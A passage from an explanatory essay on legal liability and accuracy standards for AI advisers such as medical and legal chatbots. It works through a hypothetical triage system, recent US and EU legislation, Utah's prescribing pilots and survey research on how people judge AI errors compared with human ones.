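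Officials and doctors also seem to use different comparisons. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), on whether the renewal system should have access to patients' health records, considers how much information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This compares the system with ordinary practice, which can be hurried. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians objects to AI renewing any prescription without a physician's review at the time, because when a patient asks for more pills, the doctor may notice that they are getting worse. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and wants common standards for deciding when an AI system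 is ready to practise, like those for licensing doctors.

Both pilot agreements leave the liability rules unchanged, so injured patients keep whatever legal remedies they already have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. But a remedy is useful only if courts recognise it, and Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy for its AI.

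### Advertising claims and accuracy warranties

A company can also set its own standard by making a promise. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of never testing whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The final order, from February 2025, prohibits it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

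The FTC compared DoNotPay's chatbot with lawyers because DoNotPay had made that comparison in its advertising. The agency didn't set that standard for all legal chatbots, and a competitor that promised only a form-filling tool would have faced a lower one. The FTC didn't have to prove that a particular subscriber had lost a case, and for the same reason the order doesn't give a subscriber who did lose one a right to damages.

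System A's figures would support an advertisement claiming "fewer harmful errors than a nurse line". They would not support "catches everything a nurse would catch", because the system misses something a nurse would catch 250 times a year. A vaguer slogan such as "as good as a nurse" could mislead callers even though it is true on average, since they would probably take it to mean the system recognises obvious emergencies.

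A business customer can ask for a contract that includes an accuracy warranty, a promise that the system will perform to a stated level. If performance falls short, the developer has broken the warranty, however careful it was. The contract has to specify what counts as an error, how the parties will count errors and over what period, and what the developer pays if there are too many.

Suppose a hospital's contract for System A allows no more than 200 harmful errors per 100,000 enquiries and requires the developer to pay $20,000 for each error above that limit. Without the $1 million fix, System A would exceed the limit by about 100 errors and the developer would owe $2 million, so the fix would be worth buying. Even with the fix, chance alone would put the count slightly above 200 in about half of all years. To collect the payments, the hospital would not have to prove that leaving out the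 fix was careless or work out which callers the fix would have saved.

But this works only if someone finds the errors. If half the people harmed never tell the hospital, the unrepaired system will appear to make 150 errors, and the developer will owe nothing. Any payments also go to the hospital rather than to the callers who were harmed. A caller normally can't enforce a contract between two other parties, so she still needs her own legal claim.

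People who use a chatbot at home rarely get a contractual promise of accuracy. Standard terms usually warn that answers may be wrong and limit the company's liability. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 entitles consumers who pay for digital content to satisfactory quality, and the seller can't exclude that right. How many wrong answers would make a chatbot unsatisfactory is an open question.

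### Bills and laws on AI liability

American legislators have proposed both reducing and increasing AI developers' liability. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents on how the system works and should behave, explain its known limits to the professionals, and keep this information up to date.

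System A wouldn't qualify while it answers callers directly. If a hospital gave it to nurses instead, and the developer published the documents, the developer would owe nothing for leaving out the fix. Callers could still sue over errors that a competent nurse should have caught. This division of liability is hard to defend when the professional can't catch the tool's mistakes.

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers over unsafe designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. OpenAI could no longer defeat a design claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. System A's developer would face much the same claim as under the risk-utility test. That claim would be worth $2 million if the 100 callers whom the fix would have protected could identify themselves.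 Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously but doesn't create any new claim, so System A's developer would owe the same amounts as before.

A New York bill would prohibit chatbots from giving substantive advice in law or any other licensed profession and let users sue over the resulting harm, according to the Legal.io article *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot would not be a defence. The bill cleared the state Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in February 2026.

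If System A's answers count as nursing advice, all 100,000 would be unlawful under the New York bill. The developer could owe $6 million for the 300 harmful answers, including the 50 that a competent nurse would also have given. It might well withdraw the system, which would leave callers worse off if they phoned the nurses instead. Under the bill, a developer cannot earn an exemption by showing that its chatbot is accurate, whereas Utah's pilots let companies try to earn one.

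A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which the legislature did not enact that year, took a different approach to strict liability. It would have made developers of certain large models liable, however careful they had been, if a model injured a non-user and did so through an act that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful if a person did it. This is close to Abbott's method of judging the machine's act against a human's. The bill would have done little for System A's callers, who are its users, and more for somebody like the radio host in the ChatGPT defamation case.

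Congress could override all of these state measures. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for federal legislation. The order itself can't repeal state statutes. The wording of any federal law would determine whether it removed only AI-specific statutes, such as AB 316, or also ordinary negligence and product claims against developers. Removing those ordinary claims would be drastic unless Congress provided a replacement, because people harmed by a chatbot might have no claim at all.

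The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier to prove. A claimant would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault influenced the AI's output if that was reasonably likely. Each of System A's callers has a one-in-three chance of being someone the fix would have saved, so the presumption would have helped them if a judge accepted one in three as reasonably likely. The developer could have tried to rebut the presumption by rerunning each conversation with the fix installed. It would have owed $6 million if it couldn't disprove any of the claims, and $2 million if it disproved the 200 from callers the fix wouldn't have saved.

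The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Directive 2024/2853 offers claimants similar help with proof, but only in product liability claims. Europeans who lose money because of an AI system's false answer, or who want to sue a careless deployer, still depend on national rules.

The table compares these measures for 100,000 enquiries to System A without the fix, assuming that everyone with a good claim sues.

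| Measure | Status | Effect on System A |
|---|---|---|
| A "careful and competent" test for nurses | UK law has one only for vehicles, with the principles still in draft in June 2026 | Passes on total errors but may fail on behaviour |
| A pilot like Utah's | Two pilots began in 2026 | May operate under review, with liability unchanged |
| Warranty of 200 errors | Depends on the contract | Owes the hospital $2 million |
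| RISE Act | US Senate bill | No protection unless professionals use the system |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill | Owes up to $2 million over the missing fix |
| AB 316 | In force in California | No change |
| New York bill | Cleared a Senate committee in February 2026 | Owes up to $6 million, or withdraws |
| Rhode Island bill | Not enacted in 2025 | Owes its own users nothing extra |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have owed $2 million to $6 million |

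### The American Law Institute's principles

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of tort law American courts often follow, is writing principles of civil liability for AI. Its council approved the project in October 2024, according to the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The participants include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Choi, Wagner and Diamantis, whose proposals for judging AI differ widely. Only members and participants can read the drafts, so public evidence of their direction comes mainly from the two law professors leading the project, Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan.

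Geistfeld explained in 2024 that there were too few decided cases to summarise. In *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's account of an interview with him, he describes the aim as finding "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". That suggests a standard closer to negligence and product liability than to a new one for machines. The interview also covered whether AI is a product or a service, and how developers and deployers should share liability. Geistfeld compared the difficulty of proving causation with cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, where experts can often show that a product raised the number of injuries but not which people it injured. The same difficulty applies to the callers whom System A's fix would have saved.

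The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits its principles to bodily injury and property damage. They would therefore cover Winters's embolism but not Moffatt's air fare, Wolf River's lost contracts or bad advice about a pension.

The same page summarises several articles by participants, which don't necessarily represent the Institute's position. One gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for developers of the largest models. Another argues that supporters of strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. A third criticises the Institute's own 1998 summary for effectively discarding the consumer-expectations test when a product malfunctions. Reviving that test could help claimants like the woman System A told to take cough syrup.

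## Arguments for an equal, a higher or a different standard

Legislators and regulators can set a standard before a company releases an AI system, but they have to decide how demanding to make it. Some scholars would hold the system to the same standard as a person doing the job. Others would hold it to a higher standard or test it differently, and in some settings there is a case for a lower standard.

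### The same injury and the safer adviser

Abbott wants the law to treat a nurse and System A alike, because a caller who stays at home with a blood clot on bad advice suffers the same $20,000 of harm whichever of them gave it. Corner reports in *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* that Abbott wants lawmakers to work out what each area of law is for and write the rules that serve that purpose best, without distinguishing between people and machines. Abbott thinks the main purpose of tort law is safety. He finds that tax also distorts the choice between people and machines. A British university that replaced a professor with an equally good machine would save money partly because it would stop paying National Insurance, a payroll tax.

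A stricter rule for machines can also keep people relying on the more dangerous adviser. Each year that such a rule leaves 100,000 callers with the nurses instead of System A, the callers suffer 200 more harmful errors, which cost $4 million. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This is partly because cars on the road collect the data that makes later ones safer.

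The argument from equal injuries also applies to callers harmed by competent nurses, though. Competent nurses harm 375 callers in every 100,000, and those callers also lose $20,000 each, but they can't recover anything under negligence law. So liability already depends on more than the injury. Someone who thinks that only the injury matters should want to compensate all of these callers, which is a respectable position, but Abbott doesn't hold it.

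"Equal" can also mean different things. If a court applies the same test to each answer, System A's developer owes $5 million and the nurses owe $2.5 million for the same number of callers. If the law instead permits both the same number of errors, System A could go from 300 errors to 500 without breaking the rule, which presumably nobody who asks for equal treatment wants.

The argument about delay is stronger, but it holds only if the stricter rule keeps people doing the job, which is doubtful when a very cheap chatbot could replace them.

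In a discussion on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, one reader called it strange to hold a self-driving car to a different standard from a human driver when the law for humans needs reform too. The reply was that AI could be a place to test new rules, which might gradually spread to other areas of life. That answers the objection only if the rules do spread.

### One flaw and 100,000 callers

The case for a higher standard starts with scale. A nurse who wrongly believes that clots in the lungs always cause chest pain endangers only her own callers. If a widely used AI system has learned the same mistake, it endangers every user who has a clot without chest pain. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) point out in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that approved medical AI is usually "locked", so it reads the same X-ray the same way on day 100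 as on day one. A chatbot's wording varies more, but every copy of the model has the same flaw.

This can make large losses much more likely without changing the average. Suppose System A makes 300 harmful errors in an average year. If each of its 100,000 callers has a separate 0.3% chance of a harmful answer, the total will nearly always be between 265 and 335. Now suppose that a bad update introduces a serious flaw about one year in ten. System A makes 200 errors in an ordinary year and 1,200 in a bad one, so the average is still

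0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 300

| | Separate errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per year | 300 | 300 |
| Average cost per year | $6 million | $6 million |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | 17 errors | 300 errors |
| Cost that one year in ten reaches | about $6.4 million | about $24 million |

The general formula for the standard deviation is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

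where n is the number of callers, p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two callers. In the example with the shared flaw, ρ is only about 0.003. Nobody could detect so weak a link by comparing two conversations, but with 100,000 callers it makes the standard deviation 17 times as large.

If the developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 million a year, separate errors will almost never use up the money. In a bad year with the shared flaw, fully compensating all 1,200 injured callers would cost $24 million, and 700 of them would get nothing if the others were paid in full. Callers would have been much safer with the nurses that year, because the nurses would have made about 500 errors.

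But demanding a lower average error rate would do little about this. If System A made a third fewer errors every year, the bad year would still cost $16 million. Compulsory insurance would help more, as would releasing each update to a few thousand callers first. A shared flaw is also easier to find than scattered mistakes, because 1,000 extra injuries of the same kind should show up in hospital records, and one correction can then protect everybody. Scale therefore justifies asking for more monitoring from a large developer than from a small nurse line, whatever average error rate the law requires.

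Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If two apps each gave harmful answers to 0.3% of callers and their errors were unrelated, both would fail about one caller in 111,000. If both apps ran on the same model, they could both fail as many as one caller in 333, and the second app's agreement would falsely reassure those callers.

Nurses don't fail independently either, because they have similar training and follow similar guidelines. In the example, a second competent nurse would repeat all 375 of the errors competent nurses make per 100,000 callers, whereas System A would repeat only 50 of them. Models from different companies may also fail in different ways. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a study in which Google's Gemini showed different biases from both GPT-4 and human doctors. Those models are old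 now, and newer ones might be more alike or less alike. This is mainly an argument for keeping several kinds of adviser available, because callers would lose the most useful second opinion if every hospital closed its nurse line and bought the same system.

### Cheap improvements and misplaced trust

Diamantis thinks machines should outperform people because they can, and one reason they can is that an improvement is cheap to copy. Teaching ten times as many nurses to recognise an embolism costs roughly ten times as much. If System A's fix costs $1 million however many people use the system, preventing each error costs $10,000 with 100,000 callers and $1,000 with a million.

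Learned Hand's formula already accounts for scale. The burden of a fix stays the same while the harm it prevents grows with the number of callers, so ordinary negligence law requires more of a widely used system without a special rule for machines. A fixed target, such as half the nurses' error rate, would account for scale less well. It could be too lenient on a large developer with many cheap fixes, and it could keep a small developer from deploying a system that would still have helped people.

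Another argument for a higher standard is that users can't judge a machine's confidence as they judge a person's. An unsure nurse may hesitate or fetch a colleague. People also judge an adviser by which questions the adviser gets wrong, and *Human Learning about AI* (2024) finds that they do the same with AI. They assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI too, so they treat a mistake on an easy question as a sign of low ability. Presumably this assumption also makes them overestimate AI. Someone who has watched a chatbot explain a rare disease may assume that it can't get chest pain wrong.

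PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* reports that people overtrusted the advice even when it was inaccurate. However, the doctors' answers in the study came from an online forum where doctors volunteer and may not write their most thorough replies.

Reducing a system's errors wouldn't stop people from trusting the wrong answers that remain, because a caller who has had 50 good answers from a chatbot has less reason to question the next one. It would help more if the system expressed doubt when it was likely to be wrong, and a regulator could test for that separately from the error rate. People also defer to confident humans, but the problem is worse with AI because the usual signs of doubt are missing.

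### Errors in different places

Matching the human error rate isn't enough if the errors affect different people. Rane and Chagal-Feferkorn both want the law to account for how machine decisions differ from human ones, and two hospital studies show that these differences can be large.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists of Varying Experience Levels in Singapore*, consultants and an AI system disagreed on 319 readings. By the study's count, the AI was right in 174 of them and the consultants in 145. Of the consultants' 174 mistakes, 157 were missed cancers, while the AI's mistakes were 66 missed cancers and 79 false alarms.

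*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared several AI services with radiologists on scans for bleeding in the brain. The AI missed about 4% of the bleeds, and the radiologists missed about 1%. The AI raised false alarms on almost 13% of the healthy scans, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. No single error rate would describe these differences well. The radiologists could see the AI's results, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform without AI.

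A law based on this argument might limit total errors and also penalise mistakes that no competent person would make. The second part would protect the woman with the cough. System A would do badly under this law, since 250 of its 300 errors are mistakes no competent person would make.

One objection to a different standard is that someone injured by a strange mistake is no worse off than someone injured by a familiar one. If the law penalised the 250 strange errors but forgave the 375 familiar ones that competent nurses make, a hospital might keep its nurses and more callers would get hurt. A "different" standard can then be a higher one in practice, without anyone having openly defended a higher standard. Strangeness does matter when it makes a safeguard fail. A nurse who reviews System A's answers may look only for the mistakes her colleagues make, so a regulator could reasonably require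 evidence that such a review catches the system's own mistakes.

### Discipline and explanations

A nurse who recommends cough syrup to a woman coughing up blood may lose her licence and will probably feel terrible about it, but no one can discipline or shame System A. Patients seem to worry about something similar. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies in which patients felt that AI systems can't learn from past mistakes as much as people can, which makes lost trust harder to repair.

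The main practical reason for discipline is to stop the mistake from happening again. The developer has an advantage here because it can correct every copy of System A at once, while a disciplined nurse improves only her own work. Courts can also make the company pay, and its managers can lose their jobs. But there may be no particular person who answers for the advice. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of those surveyed thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. There is no such doctor for a chatbot that people use at home, so this concern supports requiring the company to name somebody responsible for safety, but it has little bearing on how many errors the company may make.

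A machine's reasons may also be impossible to recover. A court can ask a nurse why she told a caller to wait, and her answer may reveal that the caller never mentioned being breathless. A language model can also write an explanation, but it may not describe the calculation behind the model's original answer. In a study of what the Danish public wanted from AI in hospitals (Ploug et al., 2021), explainability came second in importance, after a physician having ultimate responsibility and ahead of testing for discrimination.

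A nurse's explanation is less reliable than it sounds, especially if she gives it two years later with a lawsuit pending. An expert can rerun System A's conversation if the developer has kept the records. The law could therefore set a different standard for record-keeping without changing the standard for the advice.

### When the alternative is no adviser

Some people would otherwise ask nobody. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), a Swedish study, notes that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it expands access to care, and cites a survey in which 17% of Americans used generative AI for health questions at least monthly. Some specialists apparently accept a version of this argument. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees. For AI that supports a dermatologist's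 diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. For AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, only 38% did. (Just 16% of those invited replied.)

Consider a system that makes 700 harmful errors per 100,000 callers, which is worse than the nurses' 500. Suppose that among people who ask nobody, 1,000 per 100,000 stay at home when they shouldn't. The system's effect then depends on who uses it:

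| What its 100,000 users would otherwise do | Harmful outcomes without it | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would call a nurse | 500 | 700 | 200 more |
| 40% would ask nobody, 60% a nurse | 700 | 700 | none |
| All would ask nobody | 1,000 | 700 | 300 fewer |

A rule banning every system that performs worse than a nurse would therefore hurt people if more than 40% of users had no other adviser.

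That percentage is hard to determine. A company has an incentive to assume that its users had nobody else to ask, and a hospital could make this true by closing its nurse line. People without a chatbot may also manage better than the argument assumes. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, access to a 2024 chatbot didn't help people choose the right next step. According to Winters's complaint, people at his church urged him to go to hospital, so his alternative to ChatGPT may have been better advice.

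It would also be unfair for the law to permanently accept worse advice for people who can't reach a nurse, because that removes some of the pressure to give them one. A lower standard seems most defensible as a condition for releasing a system for a limited time to a defined group, such as people in a region without a nurse line. It doesn't excuse the developer from making a fix that costs less than the harm it prevents, because people with no other adviser benefit from that fix as much as anyone.

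### What people accept

Lenskjold and colleagues began asking about acceptable error rates after their hospital in Copenhagen introduced an AI system that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the system misdiagnosed its first patient. In February 2022 they asked staff at a morning conference how often radiologists and reporting radiographers may make mistakes on this task, and then how often AI may. The 44 people in the analysis, who included secretaries and administrators, accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

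In earlier research, humans made errors in 10% to 14% of such readings compared with experts, and the same AI system made errors in 13%. So the staff accepted roughly the existing human error rate but set a much stricter limit for AI, which would have ruled out a system that performed about as well as humans. The survey was small and informal. Everybody answered the question about humans first, and Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one participant who would have allowed AI an 80% error rate.

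Shariff and colleagues ran three studies of self-driving cars with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving car, and the rest about a car driven by an Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At high levels of safety, people were more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car.

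People's opinions of their own driving explain part of this. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. In a second study of 896 people, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

In the third study, the researchers told about half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

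The idea that people judge machines' mistakes more harshly goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Some participants used application files to predict how well business students would do, and others predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants first saw the model's past results, a human's, both or neither. They then chose whose predictions would determine their pay.

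The model was more accurate in every study. Humans' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's with the students and 90% to 97% larger with the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results, mistakes included, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model beat the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing the human's larger mistakes usually did little to reduce confidence in the human.

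This aversion isn't fixed. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They concluded that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Another meta-analysis, described by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as with predicting a product's sales but not advice about one's own chest pain.

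For medical advice, the most useful recent evidence comes from the Swedish study by Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026). In 2025 they mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. One scenario described a nurse who assesses people with chest pain. The nurse refers 84 out of 100 people with real emergencies and 66 out of 100 people who don't need referral.

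| Out of 100 people in each group | Nurse | AI, as physicians require | AI, as the public requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Needless referrals | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups clearly wanted AI to do better than the nurse, but the published results don't show what they would have demanded of a new nurse. People who learn that nurses miss 16 of every 100 emergencies may want better nurses too, so this survey is weaker evidence of a double standard than the studies that asked about both AI and humans.

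### Whether attitudes can set the standard

One reason to take these answers seriously is that the people who give them also bear the risk. Product liability law already gives weight to expectations, through California's consumer-expectations test and the European directive. But the directive refers to the safety a person is *entitled* to expect, so a court can't rely on a poll alone.

Some of the expectations would leave people worse off if they became law. Suppose an AI system caught 90 of the 100 chest-pain emergencies and made 50 needless referrals. It would fail both Swedish groups' requirements, so patients would still see a nurse who misses 6 more emergencies and makes 16 more needless referrals. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson said that an AI that never misses a serious disease is easy to build, because it only has to call everyone sick.

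People can also dislike being harmed by a safeguard so much that they choose less protection. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

People also don't always care more about AI accuracy when the stakes are higher. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, analysed answers from 170 people in a 2024 survey. Accuracy was "extremely important" to 24% of them for AI tools at work but to only 9% for tools in their personal lives. Yet personal use can carry higher stakes than most office work, as when someone asks a chatbot about chest pain.

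The reasons behind an attitude can still be good evidence. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people drew broader conclusions from an AI error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its mistakes. It is sensible to expect a locked system to repeat its errors, since one that misreads an X-ray today will misread the same X-ray tomorrow. Distrusting a different company's system because of that error is less sensible, unless both use the same model. A legislator could accept the worry about repeated errors and require monitoring, without limiting errors to the number that worried people say they would allow.

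What people will tolerate also affects how safe a system is in practice, because a safer car saves nobody if people refuse to ride in it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes an experiment in which people gave poorer descriptions of their symptoms when they believed they were dealing with AI rather than a doctor. Distrust could therefore raise System A's error rate, and a developer that tested it only on complete and careful descriptions would miss this.

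Surveys would be more useful if they made people choose between realistic options. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence* did this by asking patients with this eye disease to rank combinations of features. The error rate and whether somebody checked the result mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI system made the decision, and they hardly cared whether the checker was human.
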